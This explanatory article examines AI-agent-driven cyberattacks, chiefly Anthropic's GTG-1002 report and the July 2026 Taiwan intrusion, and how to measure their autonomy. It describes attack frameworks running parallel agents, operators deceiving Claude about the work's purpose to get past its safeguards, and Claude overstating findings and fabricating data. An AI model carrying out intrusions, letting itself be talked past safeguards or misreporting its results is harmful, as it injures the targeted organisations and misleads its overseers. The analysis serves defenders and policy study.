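# Near-autonomous and fully autonomous cyberattacks by AI agents, and how much faster they make an intrusion

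## How does an intrusion unfold, and what can an AI agent do in it?

A cyberattack by AI agents is an intrusion into computer systems in which software built on a large language model (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) chooses and carries out most of the steps that a human hacker would otherwise take. Investigators have documented several since 2025 but disagree about what to call them. The disagreement became public in August 2026, when the Israeli security company Dream published its analysis of a four-day intrusion into Taiwanese government systems in July. Some outlets called the attack fully autonomous, including SecureWorld in *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026), TechRadar, and the Taipei Times in an editorial (2026). Dream had used the weaker term "near-autonomous", and so did CyberScoop in its headline, *Researchers observe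 first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan*.

Kevin Surace, chief executive of the security company TokenCore, told SC Media that he preferred "near-autonomous" because people had still selected the targets, defined the objectives and assembled the software. The outlets that used "fully autonomous" did not really dispute this. SecureWorld, one of those outlets, quoted a security executive, Diana Kelley, who said that humans appeared to have picked the initial targets. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much human involvement a "fully autonomous" attack can include.

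The label matters because skilled people are scarce. If an operation has to wait for someone to approve its next move, the number and pace of attacks depend on how many such people the attacker employs. Otherwise, they depend mostly on how much the attacker can spend on computing. The label also affects what governments should prepare for, and an expert at the Taiwan Network Information Center told CNN (2026) that no country yet has the laws, defences and policies it needs. In November 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reported another attack claimed to be the first.

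### The stages of an intrusion

MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques that most of the security industry uses, divides an attack into 14 categories, but six stages are enough to follow the cases here.

An attacker begins by finding out which systems a target has, how they connect and where they may be weak. This stage, called reconnaissance, takes patience more than skill, because most of what the attacker checks offers no way in. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a case in July 2026 in which an agent had a list of 25,209 exposed systems in China. The agent sampled about 100, probed roughly 40, found three that ran a vulnerable software version, and got into none of them.

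The attacker then looks for a weakness by considering what might be wrong with the systems found and testing each possibility. Experience helps because many leads are false and each takes time to check. Exploitation means using a weakness to gain access or run commands. It can take an expert weeks if the attack requires new code, but very little time if someone has already published working code.

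Once inside, the attacker usually turns to credential theft, which means collecting passwords, keys and login tokens. Trying them out is repetitive and needs little skill. Lateral movement, going from the first system to others on the same network, probably requires the most judgement, because the attacker has to make sense of an unfamiliar network while avoiding notice. The last stage is exfiltration, or copying data out. The copying can be quick, but somebody still has to read through the data and decide what is worth having.

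Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives a rough idea of how an agent and its operator divide the work in two of these stretches. Anthropic had caught a group using its Claude models against about 30 organisations, and believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. In its example of a break-in, the agent worked for one to four hours, from scanning the target to a first look around inside, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the exploitation. In its example of a database theft, the agent took two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes. These figures don't show how much faster the agent made the work, because Anthropic did not say how long a human team would have needed.

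Real attacks do not always follow this order. Most of the break-ins by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective, began with credentials the attackers already had, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). They could skip much of the work of breaking in.

An agent can now take part in every stage of an intrusion, but most attackers who use AI do not use it at every stage. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, sorted the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 into the ATT&CK categories. In 69 percent of the accounts, people used the model to build malware or other tools before an attack. In only 54 accounts, or 6.5 percent, did they use it for lateral movement. Over the year, activity shifted slightly towards work inside a victim's network, and the accounts the researchers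 rated most dangerous were the ones doing this work.

### Agents, frameworks, scripts and chatbots

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so it can act, read the result and choose its next step. A person who asks a chatbot for help with an attack has to carry out each step themselves and report any errors back to it. A script can run unattended, but it can only follow the branches its author foresaw.

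In the Unit 42 case, the agent first targeted a known flaw in one product, then discovered that the flaw worked only with settings its targets did not have. A script would have failed or continued down its list, but the agent judged the whole product a poor target, surveyed how widely ten families of products were in use, looked up which recent flaws had public attack code, and chose a different product. Unit 42 found no sign that the operator had asked for the change. The second choice also failed, because the forms needed for the attack required a login.

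A single agent of this kind tends to lose its way in a long operation, and so attackers build an attack framework around it: software that assigns tasks, stores findings and decides what runs next. In the 2025 espionage campaign the framework broke each attack into small technical jobs, handed them to separate copies of Claude, and kept track of how far each had got. Frameworks also let agents work in parallel. The one used in Taiwan ran up to eight at a time, and Lagonsin (2026), in *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach*, describes how it gave them different targets, techniques and possible ways in. (TechRadar turned these into eight AI models, which is a different thing.)

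The framework also stores information between sessions, because a language model can't do this on its own. One Chinese-speaking group in Anthropic's 2026 report saved its target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions so it could resume any session in the middle of a campaign. The framework connects the model to tools such as network scanners, web browsers and password crackers. The 2025 group took nearly all of these tools from open-source projects, and Anthropic found that the group's custom work was in connecting them.

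Guru and colleagues think the framework contributes a great deal compared with the model. They gave the 2025 group the maximum risk score of 100, although it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of accounts they rated as medium risk. In their view, the group differed from those accounts in how it chained the techniques together. However, the score isn't independent support for that view, because it is Anthropic's own and one of its three components is how much the model contributed to the harm.

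A framework also moves human effort earlier. Dream, quoted by CyberScoop, wrote that a system working at this level "takes more work than 'just' running a model", and listed the tuning and coordination involved. But Anthropic reports that anyone can now download public frameworks that reproduce much of the 2025 group's design. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* goes further, arguing that the barrier to entry is collapsing because the lone operator in the Unit 42 case put together tooling comparable to that used against Taiwan. That seems too strong, since his agent compromised nobody and all of his confirmed successes came from attacks he ran by hand.

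### Four kinds of weakness

The skills an agent needs depend on the kind of weakness it is looking for. A zero-day is a vulnerability that an attacker exploits before the vendor has learned of it or fixed it. For example, a flaw in a messaging app could let a stranger take over the phone while the app's maker is unaware of the flaw. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes the first zero-day attack code that the company believes an attacker developed with AI.

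An n-day is a vulnerability that is already public or patched but can still be exploited on devices without the patch, such as a home router whose owner never installed the update. The first two flaws that the agent tried in the Unit 42 case were n-days. Much of the intellectual work of exploiting an n-day is already on the internet, which leaves the attacker to find machines that haven't been updated.

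A misconfiguration is a fault in how somebody set up a product whose code may be sound, such as a shared folder of payslips that opens for anyone with the link. A weak credential is a password or key that an attacker can easily guess, such as an office password made from the employee's staff number. Vendors can't issue a patch for either of these, and neither appears in the public catalogue of numbered vulnerabilities that many companies use to plan their repairs. Tenable found no single catalogued flaw behind the Taiwan attack, which used misconfigurations and weak credentials.

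### Where the evidence comes from

Public knowledge of these attacks comes mainly from AI companies' reports on misuse of their models, investigators who respond to break-ins, and attackers' servers left open by mistake.

An AI company can read what an attacker asked its model to do and what the model replied, but it can see much less of everything else. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only the use of Claude, so its reports leave out attackers who rely on other models, and would largely have left out the operators in the Taiwan and Unit 42 cases. The model's own account of its success is also poor evidence. In the 2025 campaign, Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, and Anthropic could confirm only a handful of successful intrusions among the roughly 30 targets.

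The reported cases are also a selected sample. Anthropic writes that the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable ones it found. The ATT&CK study includes only the 832 accounts with enough detail to classify. The share of these at medium risk or above rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

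Outsiders can rarely check any of this. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont complained in CyberScoop's coverage of the 2025 report that it contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders can look for in their own records. The 2026 report includes indicators for several of its cases, which meets part of his objection. The commercial motives are harder to judge, because a company that sells AI for cyber defence gains from alarm about AI attacks but hardly gains from news that criminals used its product.

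Incident responders collect evidence from the victim's side. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), for example, combines evidence from break-ins that Mandiant, Google's response firm, investigated with data from Google's Gemini models and the group's own research. Victim-side evidence best shows whether an attacker got in and what they took. It is weaker on who made the decisions, because a server log records a login but not whether a person or an agent chose to attempt it. The intruder's speed and clumsiness offer some clues, and Otto reports that the tools in Google's November case left noisy traces.

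Responders occasionally get hold of more. ITPro reports that one attacker, who planned, built and ran a credential theft in under six hours, had installed the framework on a compromised organisation's cloud systems. That is presumably how Google learned of the written instructions the attacker's agents followed. But responders only learn of break-ins that somebody notices. SC Media quotes Trey Ford of the security company Bugcrowd as saying that the Taiwan case was not the first AI-driven attack on a government, only "the first one we've heard about". Victims also have reason to make the damage sound contained.

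An attacker's open server gives the most complete record of an attack, including failed attempts. Dream worked from an archive of 1,395 files. In the Unit 42 case, the agent caused the leak when, on an instruction from its operator, it began sharing files from the wrong folder, which exposed his tools, target lists and session logs. The record was still incomplete because the operator had deleted a file listing an unknown number of further targets, and one of his coding tools had saved no conversations. Unit 42 was also "unable to recover additional operator input beyond the initial task".

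The surviving files contain no instruction from the operator after the first, but that doesn't prove he sent none. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, an account from a security centre at the University of Texas, says he sent a single instruction and walked away, which may be true but goes beyond what the files show.

Others cannot easily check the archive either, because Dream, which found it, keeps it private and declined to share its data with Reuters, according to *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026). The article also reports that the Taiwanese government's own investigation found that the hackers had combined manual operations with AI agents, whereas Dream had described a framework that could adapt "without human intervention". The two accounts may well be compatible, since files that the agents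 produced would hold little trace of anything a person did by hand from another machine.

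## What counts as autonomy, and how is it measured?

Whether an attack was autonomous depends on which human decisions one counts. Seven come up in most of the published cases.

| Decision | What to find out |
|---|---|
| Choosing the target | Did a person name the organisation, supply a list, or only describe a kind of victim? |
| Setting the goal | Did a person say what the attack was for, such as stealing data or money? |
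| Building the framework | Who wrote and tuned the software that runs the agents? |
| Picking the technique | Who chose which weakness to try, and what to do when it failed? |
| Approving escalation | Did the operation wait for a person before breaking in, using stolen passwords or moving to new systems? |
| Judging results | Who checked that a finding was real, or that stolen data was worth keeping? |
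| Deciding to stop | Who gave up on a target or ended the operation? |

People normally make the first three decisions before an attack starts, while the other four come up as it runs. In its loosest use, "autonomous" refers only to technique. Matthews (2026) wrote in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* that exploit_agent, a hacking system Google reported on in November 2026, could attempt attacks "without a hacker directing each step". That description would still fit if a person had approved every break-in. A stricter use requires that no person makes any of the last four decisions. The outlets that called the Taiwan attack fully autonomous seem to have meant something like this, because they didn't dispute that people had chosen the targets. Kevin Surace, who objects to the term, counts the first three decisions as well.

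A definition that counts building the attack framework as human involvement is probably too strict, because no attack would qualify as fully autonomous until agents began to build their own attack tools unprompted. Whether to count a person's choice of target is less clear, since an agent that picks its own victims might attack organisations its operator had never thought of. But the pace of attacks depends on whether the operation has to wait for a person, and an operator can supply a thousand targets at once. It therefore makes most sense to call an attack fully autonomous if no person acts between its launch and its result, and to report separately who chose the target.

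A person can also make a decision in advance, as a rule that covers every case. An operator who sets up the framework to let agents use any password they find has approved that escalation, even if he isn't watching when it happens. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a threat model for systems of many agents, describes agents that act "under standing authorities" in roughly this way. Each decision can therefore be classified as made by a person at the time, by a person beforehand as a rule, or by the agent.

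### The GTG-1002 campaign

The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 is a good test case because the company described the human role in some detail. Anthropic, which calls the group GTG-1002, detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping it, banning accounts as it found them. The roughly 30 targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. SC Media estimated that the handful of confirmed intrusions meant three to five organisations, a success rate of roughly 10 to 17 percent.

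The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, explained what people did. Together with the full report from Anthropic, his account gives these answers:

| Decision | Who made it in the GTG-1002 campaign |
|---|---|
| Choosing the target | People |
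| Setting the goal | People, though Claude judged which stolen data had intelligence value |
| Building the framework | People |
| Picking the technique | Mostly Claude |
| Approving escalation | People |
| Judging results | Both: Claude tested and sorted its findings, and people reviewed them |
| Deciding to stop | People decided what data to take and keep; Anthropic does not report who gave up on the targets that held out |

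Klein said building the framework was the hardest part of the system and took the most human work. After that, an operator entered a target and clicked a button. People then approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials to reach other systems, and access to particularly sensitive systems.

It isn't entirely clear at what point in the attack a person first gave approval. In the full report's example, the first human review came after Claude had found a weakness and confirmed that it could exploit it. Klein described an earlier pause, in which Claude listed the systems it had found and waited for someone to look at the list before testing them. The group may have used both checks, and CyberScoop counted at least four human checks in Anthropic's diagram of the attack.

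### Share of the work

The most widely repeated figure from the campaign is that AI did 80 to 90 percent of it, but Anthropic has described the figure in more than one way. In the full report, it is a share of "all tactical work", which presumably means carrying out the attack, not choosing the targets or building the framework. In the shorter web summary, it is a share of "the campaign". The full report also puts the human part at 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". The human share would probably be larger if total effort included building the framework, which Klein called the hardest part.

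Other writers have stretched the figure further, applying it to the operation as a whole. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) write in *When AI Agents Attack* that AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation "without human guidance". Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* also applies the figure this way and describes the campaign as "planned and executed primarily by an AI system", although Anthropic attributes the planning mainly to people.

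Anthropic based its estimate of 80 to 90 percent on the operation's tempo, the volume of requests and patterns of activity, but it published no formula. In its two worked examples, the break-in and the database theft, humans accounted for only about 3 to 5 percent of the time, less than the 10 to 20 percent that the estimate implies. This assumes that the low figure for the operator's time goes with the low figure for the agent's, and the high with the high. Counting requests would probably make the human share even smaller, since Claude made thousands of them at the peak. The estimate is therefore more likely to be an analyst's overall judgement than a measurement.

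The request rate is also weaker evidence of autonomy than Anthropic suggests. Anthropic states in its full report that the tempo "proves the use of an autonomous model". In its web summary, it first gave the rate as thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. Even at the lower rate, a person could not have typed each request. But a framework could send requests that fast while a person made every important choice.

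Suppose a criminal's attack on a ferry company takes 100 actions. Her AI agent carries out 90 of them, looking over the company's systems, testing them for weaknesses and copying files. She uses the other ten to pick the company, decide to go after passenger records, set up the framework, select the weakness to use, approve the break-in, check that the records are genuine and call a halt. The AI's share is 90 percent, although she made all seven decisions on the checklist. If she has the agent look over another 900 systems before she chooses one, its share rises to 99 percent, although her control over the attack hasn't changed.

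The share of actions an agent performs can also understate its autonomy. An agent might choose its own victim, goal and methods but rely on a person to solve the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. That person could perform half of the actions without making any of the decisions.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counted as finished. Claude made about 80 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each instruction from a person led to about ten actions by Claude, so if an instruction counts as one action, Claude took around 90 percent of the actions even though people made most of the planning decisions. These were ordinary programming sessions, and a language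 model classified the decisions, so the exact numbers may not apply to cyberattacks.

The same data suggests that skilled operators raise the AI's share of the actions. An expert's instruction led to about 12 actions, and a novice's to about five. On the same rough count, Claude would take about 92 percent of the actions with an expert and 83 percent with a novice. A high share could therefore mean that the attacker knows the job well enough to delegate it, though people tend to conclude nearly the opposite.

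### Human decision points

The number of times an operation waits for a person is more relevant to the pace of attacks. Anthropic estimated "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign" for GTG-1002.

This count also depends on what a campaign is. In the full report, operators "began campaigns by inputting a target", so a campaign seems to mean the attack on one organisation. With about 30 targets, the whole operation could have involved 120 to 180 critical decisions if every attack had run its full course. Most didn't, so the true number was probably well below that, but well above six.

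Counting decisions gives them all equal weight, although choosing to attack a government ministry matters more than agreeing to try another password. It also doesn't distinguish careful review from automatic approval. In Anthropic's break-in example, the operator took as little as two minutes to review the findings and approve the exploitation. That could be enough for an expert reading a clear summary, or the approval could have been a formality, with Claude in effect making the decision. It would help to know how often operators refused or sent Claude back to do more work, but Anthropic hasn't published this.

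People can also supervise an agent without approving its actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users (a turn is a stretch of work between a person's instruction and the agent's next stop). They seem to have moved from checking each step to watching and stepping in when something went wrong. A count of approvals would understate their involvement, and it would miss an operator who watches closely but never needs to step in.

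### Time without human input

Researchers can also measure how long an agent runs before it stops or someone interrupts it. In the same study, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1 percent of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was steady and didn't jump when Anthropic released new models, so the company thinks it came partly from users trusting the agent with more.

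Anthropic calls this an imperfect proxy for autonomy. A better model may finish the same job sooner, and several agents working in parallel will finish sooner than one, so better technology can shorten runs and lower the score. But an agent that spends three hours repeating a failed attempt would score very well.

Running time is also easy to confuse with the task-length estimates that the research organisation METR publishes, which measure how hard a task is by how long it would take a person. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The model itself doesn't necessarily work for five hours. METR also tests models in an idealised setting where nobody interacts with them.

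Claude's one to four hours on the GTG-1002 break-in were not one unbroken run, because it needed the operator's approval between preparing the attack and launching it. The two to six hours on the database theft may have been unbroken, since the review came at the end. By this measure, the theft was more autonomous than the break-in, even though a person decided what data to take.

Klein told CyberScoop that the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to do nothing on a Chinese holiday. He offered this as circumstantial evidence that the operators were Chinese, but it also suggests that the agents depended on people being at work, since software that needed no operator could have continued overnight. The operators may simply have preferred to watch the agents, but that would also be a form of supervision.

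### Graded levels

Several writers have tried to grade autonomy on a single scale, usually by adapting the car industry's levels for self-driving. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) proposes six levels for security tools. At Level 2, a model suggests steps and a person carries them out. A Level 3 system can complete whole attack sequences in well-defined situations but needs people to handle unusual cases and check results. A Level 4 system can carry out the full security assessment with minimal human help. A Level 5 system needs no human under any conditions, and a system doesn't qualify if a person can veto anything, even in a review afterwards.

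Mayoral-Vilches's main example is XBOW, a system that finds security flaws. Its maker called it "fully autonomous", but the company's staff reviewed its reports before submitting them to HackerOne, a platform that pays for such reports. On the checklist, this means people kept the job of judging results. However, the company said it reviewed the reports to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools, so the review doesn't prove that XBOW needed human help. Mayoral-Vilches also develops a competing system, which he uses as his example of Level 4.

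The scale fits attackers badly in one respect. In his summary, Level 4 differs from Level 3 in that the system can also fix the weaknesses it finds, which an intruder has little reason to do. Recorded Future's *AI Malware* has a five-level scale for classifying attackers' use of AI. Its first three levels describe how far attackers have brought AI into their work, from experiments to routine use within an attack. Only the top two concern who is in charge. At Level 4, agents plan and act with a person in the loop, and at Level 5 they run whole campaigns with no human oversight. The company placed only one case, the contested GTG-1002, at Level 4, and at the time of writing had found no verified case at Level 5.

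On Mayoral-Vilches's scale, the same campaign would reach Level 3 at most, because he caps any system that requires human clicks at that level. Both scales end at 5 but grade different things, so the ratings of "Level 4" and "Level 3" don't reflect a disagreement about the facts.

Scales also tend to mix up what an agent can do with what its operator lets it do. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability tests. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision and shows how a developer can vary it without changing the model's capability. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) similarly gives companies deploying agents one scale for ability and another for the autonomy they allow. The distinction applies to attackers too. GTG-1002 may have kept approvals in place because Claude could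 not have gone on alone, or only because the group did not want to risk letting it.

The term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent", or HACCA, combines autonomy and capability. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy introduced it, and Just Security published their summary. A HACCA plans and executes operations from start to finish rather than assisting a human operator. It must also manage operations that now require roughly tens of experienced hackers, several months and at least a million dollars. The researchers chose this threshold because they think it separates opportunistic attacks from sustained campaigns with strategic effects. They suggest that such systems could be feasible before the end of the decade.

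GTG-1002 falls short of this definition because people kept approving its moves. The agent in the Unit 42 case may have run with no further instructions, but it falls far short on skill because it didn't break into anything. An attack can therefore be fully autonomous without involving a HACCA, so fully autonomous attacks may have happened even if no HACCA exists yet. The definition doesn't require the agent to choose its own targets. In one of the paper's illustrations, an attacker directs a HACCA at a whole sector, such as energy, and lets it work through the organisations unsupervised.

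*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* separates five aspects of autonomy: how long the task runs, how many kinds of action the agent can take, how open its environment is, how much authority it has, and whether it can create further agents. It mostly avoids a single grade, which seems the better approach for attacks as well. A list of who made which decision is harder to summarize than "Level 4", but it keeps more information, and two people can check it against the same evidence.

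### The dispute over Anthropic's report

Security researchers criticized the November 2025 report as soon as it came out, often for providing too little evidence. Kevin Beaumont complained that it lacked indicators of compromise, and The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* points out that Anthropic did not name any of the open-source tools the group had used. The Stack contrasts this with an October 2025 report by the security company Volexity that included techniques and indicators for another suspected Chinese group using language models. According to a copy of a BleepingComputer article in the AI Incident Database, Anthropic did not answer the outlet's requests for technical information.

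Some critics also questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at its competitor Meta, accused the company of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things "that nobody else can". Anthropic says the operators did this by deceiving Claude about the purpose of the work, and that their sustained activity eventually led to their detection.

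Klein responded to the complaint about evidence by saying that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others under existing agreements, but did not want to release them publicly. The sharing would help some defenders, but everyone else still can't check the report. SC Media also noted that Anthropic had not explained how it traced the group to the Chinese state, and that no government agency had publicly confirmed the link. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model when they were likely to be caught, and speculated that they had wanted to be seen.

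Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, asked for evidence that would show how autonomous the campaign was. She wanted to know how often humans had to intervene, where the model had invented things, and which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard tools. Anthropic's two worked examples provide only a small part of this evidence. Indicators of compromise would not have settled how autonomous the campaign was, and doubts about who was behind it don't affect that question.

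The two sides are closer on how much work humans did than their argument suggests. Anthropic called the campaign the first documented case of a cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale", but in the same report it described people approving each major escalation and said Claude's fabricated findings were an obstacle to full autonomy. Klein told CyberScoop that the work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten, but that "you still need a human operator", which was why Anthropic had not called it fully automatic. AI Risk Explorer's *An Inflection Point in AI-Led Cyberattacks* quotes Jeff Sims of the security company Infoblox, who thought the attack a definite advance but "still gated by human reasoning in key decision boundaries".

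The campaign therefore fits "near-autonomous" well, if Anthropic's description of it is accurate. There is some reason to trust that description, because a company trying only to make its model look powerful would be unlikely to have stressed how often the model made things up. The percentage deserves much less trust. Anthropic wrote in its web summary that the attack ran "without substantial human intervention", which is fair as a description of the hours people put in but misleading if it refers to the decisions they made.

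Anthropic has since argued that the industry lacks a standard way to record this kind of autonomy. Guru and colleagues found that GTG-1002's techniques covered 13 of the 14 categories in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques, but the catalogue had no entry for an agent linking attack stages together or changing course by itself. Investigators can use it to record that an intruder stole a password and moved to another system, but they have no standard code for whether a person approved the move. Anthropic says it is discussing with MITRE how to extend the catalogue.

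## Who did what in the July 2026 attack on Taiwan's government?

Outsiders have only one company's analysis of the attackers' files and a few short statements from the Taiwanese authorities about the July 2026 attack on Taiwan's government. These sources mostly agree about how the attack unfolded, but they contain much less about what people did while the agents were running. The dispute over how autonomous the attack was depends on that missing information. In the GTG-1002 case, Anthropic could read much of what the operators asked Claude to do.

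### Four days in July

The attack ran from 1 to 4 July, according to Tenable. The operators built their attack framework from two open-source projects, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw. The framework attacked in 12 waves, with up to eight agents at a time.

The agents started from one government web portal. They used information the portal published about its login system to find connected systems, and eventually mapped 21. They also followed a link to a public documentation site, downloaded sample code for the national login system and searched it for flaws. Tenable reports that Dream described this as a fully autonomous decision. Nothing the agents found in the code led to a confirmed break-in.

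They got in through more ordinary faults, including weak passwords, and compromised 85 accounts. SecureWorld reports that 84 of these also gave access to internal systems. The agents took credentials for internal databases and at least 2,564 personnel records. Blanchard and Satter say the records came from the justice ministry. Lagonsin says the agents also set up lasting access to one government web application.

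The operation then expanded to government IT suppliers, a government email system, the nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. In the passage that CyberScoop quotes, Dream wrote only that the framework was "scanning them all in parallel" for weaknesses. Scanning is reconnaissance, and attackers scan most systems on the internet all the time, so Dream's wording gives no reason to think that the agents broke into the nuclear safety agency or any of the energy companies. Lagonsin and Paganini use stronger wording. Lagonsin says that the operation "moved into" the nuclear agency and the energy companies, and Paganini (2026), in *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan*, says that it "expanded to hit" them.

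### Who made each decision

The checklist from the GTG-1002 case gives less certain answers here.

| Decision | Who made it in the Taiwan attack |
|---|---|
| Choosing the target | People chose the first target; unclear for the later ones |
| Setting the goal | People, though nobody has published what the goal was |
| Building the framework | People |
| Picking the technique | Mostly the agents |
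| Approving escalation | Unclear: no account describes a person approving anything |
| Judging results | The agents checked their own findings; unclear who judged the stolen data |
| Deciding to stop | The agents dropped approaches that failed; nobody has reported why the operation ended |

The first two answers are inferences, but fairly safe ones, because the framework needed somewhere to start and something to look for.

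There is better evidence that people built and tuned the framework, because Dream commented on how much work this took. But its quoted remarks don't make clear when the operators did it. If they finished before 1 July, they may have had nothing more to do, but if they adjusted the framework between waves, they took part in the attack as it ran.

The agents seem to have made most of the technical choices. They decided which connected systems to map and changed tactics when blocked. According to the Financial Times report that Paganini relays, the framework kept re-ranking possible routes as evidence came in, and when a route failed, it sent another agent to search the internet for a new approach.

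Some of this initiative probably came from the framework's design. Dream, as quoted by CyberScoop, wrote that the framework "implements dedicated research phases" called Learning Cycles, in which it looked for techniques suited to its target. The operators seem to have built these phases in. If so, a person decided beforehand that the agents should stop and do research, and the agents chose what to look up and how to use it.

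The underlying models had safeguards against this kind of work. CyberScoop reports that the operators bypassed them, while Tenable reports that the agents did.

The published accounts also leave out who started each wave. If a person reviewed the results of each wave and launched the next, the attack had 11 human decision points after the first launch, about three a day. If the framework started each new wave itself, there may have been none. SecureWorld writes that the framework adapted "without a human directing the next move", but a person could still have decided when each wave began.

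The timing of the activity might help here, as it did with GTG-1002, which kept office hours. The Taiwan attack ran from a Wednesday to a Saturday, so its operators did not keep strictly to a working week. Trey Ford of Bugcrowd told SC Media that an agent "never stops working", but no one has published an hourly record showing whether these agents worked through the night.

Ford also thinks an agent can't know which of 21 systems matters to the organisation that runs them. That seems too strong, since Claude sorted stolen data by its intelligence value for GTG-1002. However, no account of the Taiwan attack describes agents doing anything similar, and a person may have gone through the personnel records afterwards.

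### Did the agents choose the new targets?

Tenable writes that the agents chose "when to expand into new sectors". If they also chose the sectors, they picked some of their own victims, which goes well beyond what Anthropic reported about GTG-1002. But the operators could have ordered the expansion after seeing the first phase work, or planned it in advance by giving the framework a longer list of targets or telling it to move on to related organisations.

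Dream's published wording fits any of these. It wrote that "the attacker didn't stop at primary targets", and "the attacker" could mean the people, the framework or both. "Primary targets" may suggest that the operators had a list that included secondary targets, or Dream may just be describing the order of events.

Tenable's analysis doesn't resolve the question either. Tenable treats the sequence of targets, from a government portal to the nuclear safety agency to the energy sector, as a clue to who was behind the attack, because it matches what Chinese intelligence has previously tried to collect on Taiwan. But the clue is much weaker if the agents chose the targets rather than people, because the sequence would then mainly be evidence of how the agents interpreted their goal.

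The suppliers are the easiest to explain as the agents' own idea, because an agent mapping government systems is likely to find the names of the companies that built them. It is less likely to find seven energy companies this way, so either the operators were interested in energy or the agents were reasoning from a fairly broad goal, such as collecting information about important infrastructure.

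Investigators had better evidence in the Unit 42 case, where the agent recorded in its notes its reasons for switching to another product. UT Austin RSOC quotes those notes. Dream may have similar notes about the expansion, but the coverage of its report doesn't quote any.

Even notes like these might not show who chose to attack the energy sector. The operators might, for example, have told the agents at the start to move on to anything important to the energy supply once they had finished with the government. The agents might then have named all seven companies themselves, and their notes would show this. But the operators would have decided to attack the sector, so it would be misleading to attribute that decision to the agents.

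A broad instruction of this kind seems the most likely explanation, because an operator wouldn't have had to step in and the agents wouldn't have had to invent a new objective. The published evidence can't rule out the alternatives.

### What the government confirmed

Paganini reports that the Ministry of Digital Affairs at first declined to confirm any specifics. On 13 August, the day after Dream published, the ministry said that overseas attackers had used AI agents such as OpenClaw against government agencies in July. Tenable overstates what the ministry confirmed by writing that it confirmed "a near-autonomous AI cyber attack" and giving Dream's figures in the same sentence. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026) attributes the 85 accounts and the personnel records to the Financial Times, and the ministry's statement, as reported there, confirms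 neither.

The ministry also described the attack as a hybrid, but English-language reports differ on what it combined. Focus Taiwan reports "conventional hacking" combined with AI agents, while Blanchard and Satter report "manual operations" combined with agent-assisted attacks. Manual operations require a person, but conventional hacking might include ordinary automated tools, which the agents could have run themselves. Liu, in *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan*, quotes the ministry as saying that "hackers combined conventional operations with AI agents", which suggests that people were involved but doesn't specify what they did.

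It isn't clear whether the ministry's account is independent of Dream's. The Financial Times reported that Dream was the first to detect the intrusion, but the ministry says that its own monitoring unit detected the attacks in July and that alerts went out from 20 July. Lagonsin says that Dream told the affected government bodies through national emergency response channels, but gives no date. If Dream's warning came before 20 July, it may have prompted the alerts.

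The July issue of *資通安全網路月報* (2026), a monthly security bulletin from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, names OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, the same two projects that Dream found. It reports that hackers using such agents breached a cloud service and leaked its data, and exploited existing flaws in individual websites. But the three types of website flaw it names are not among the entry methods that Lagonsin lists from Dream's research. According to SecureWorld, the attackers' agents had flagged one of the three as a possible flaw and then ruled it out.

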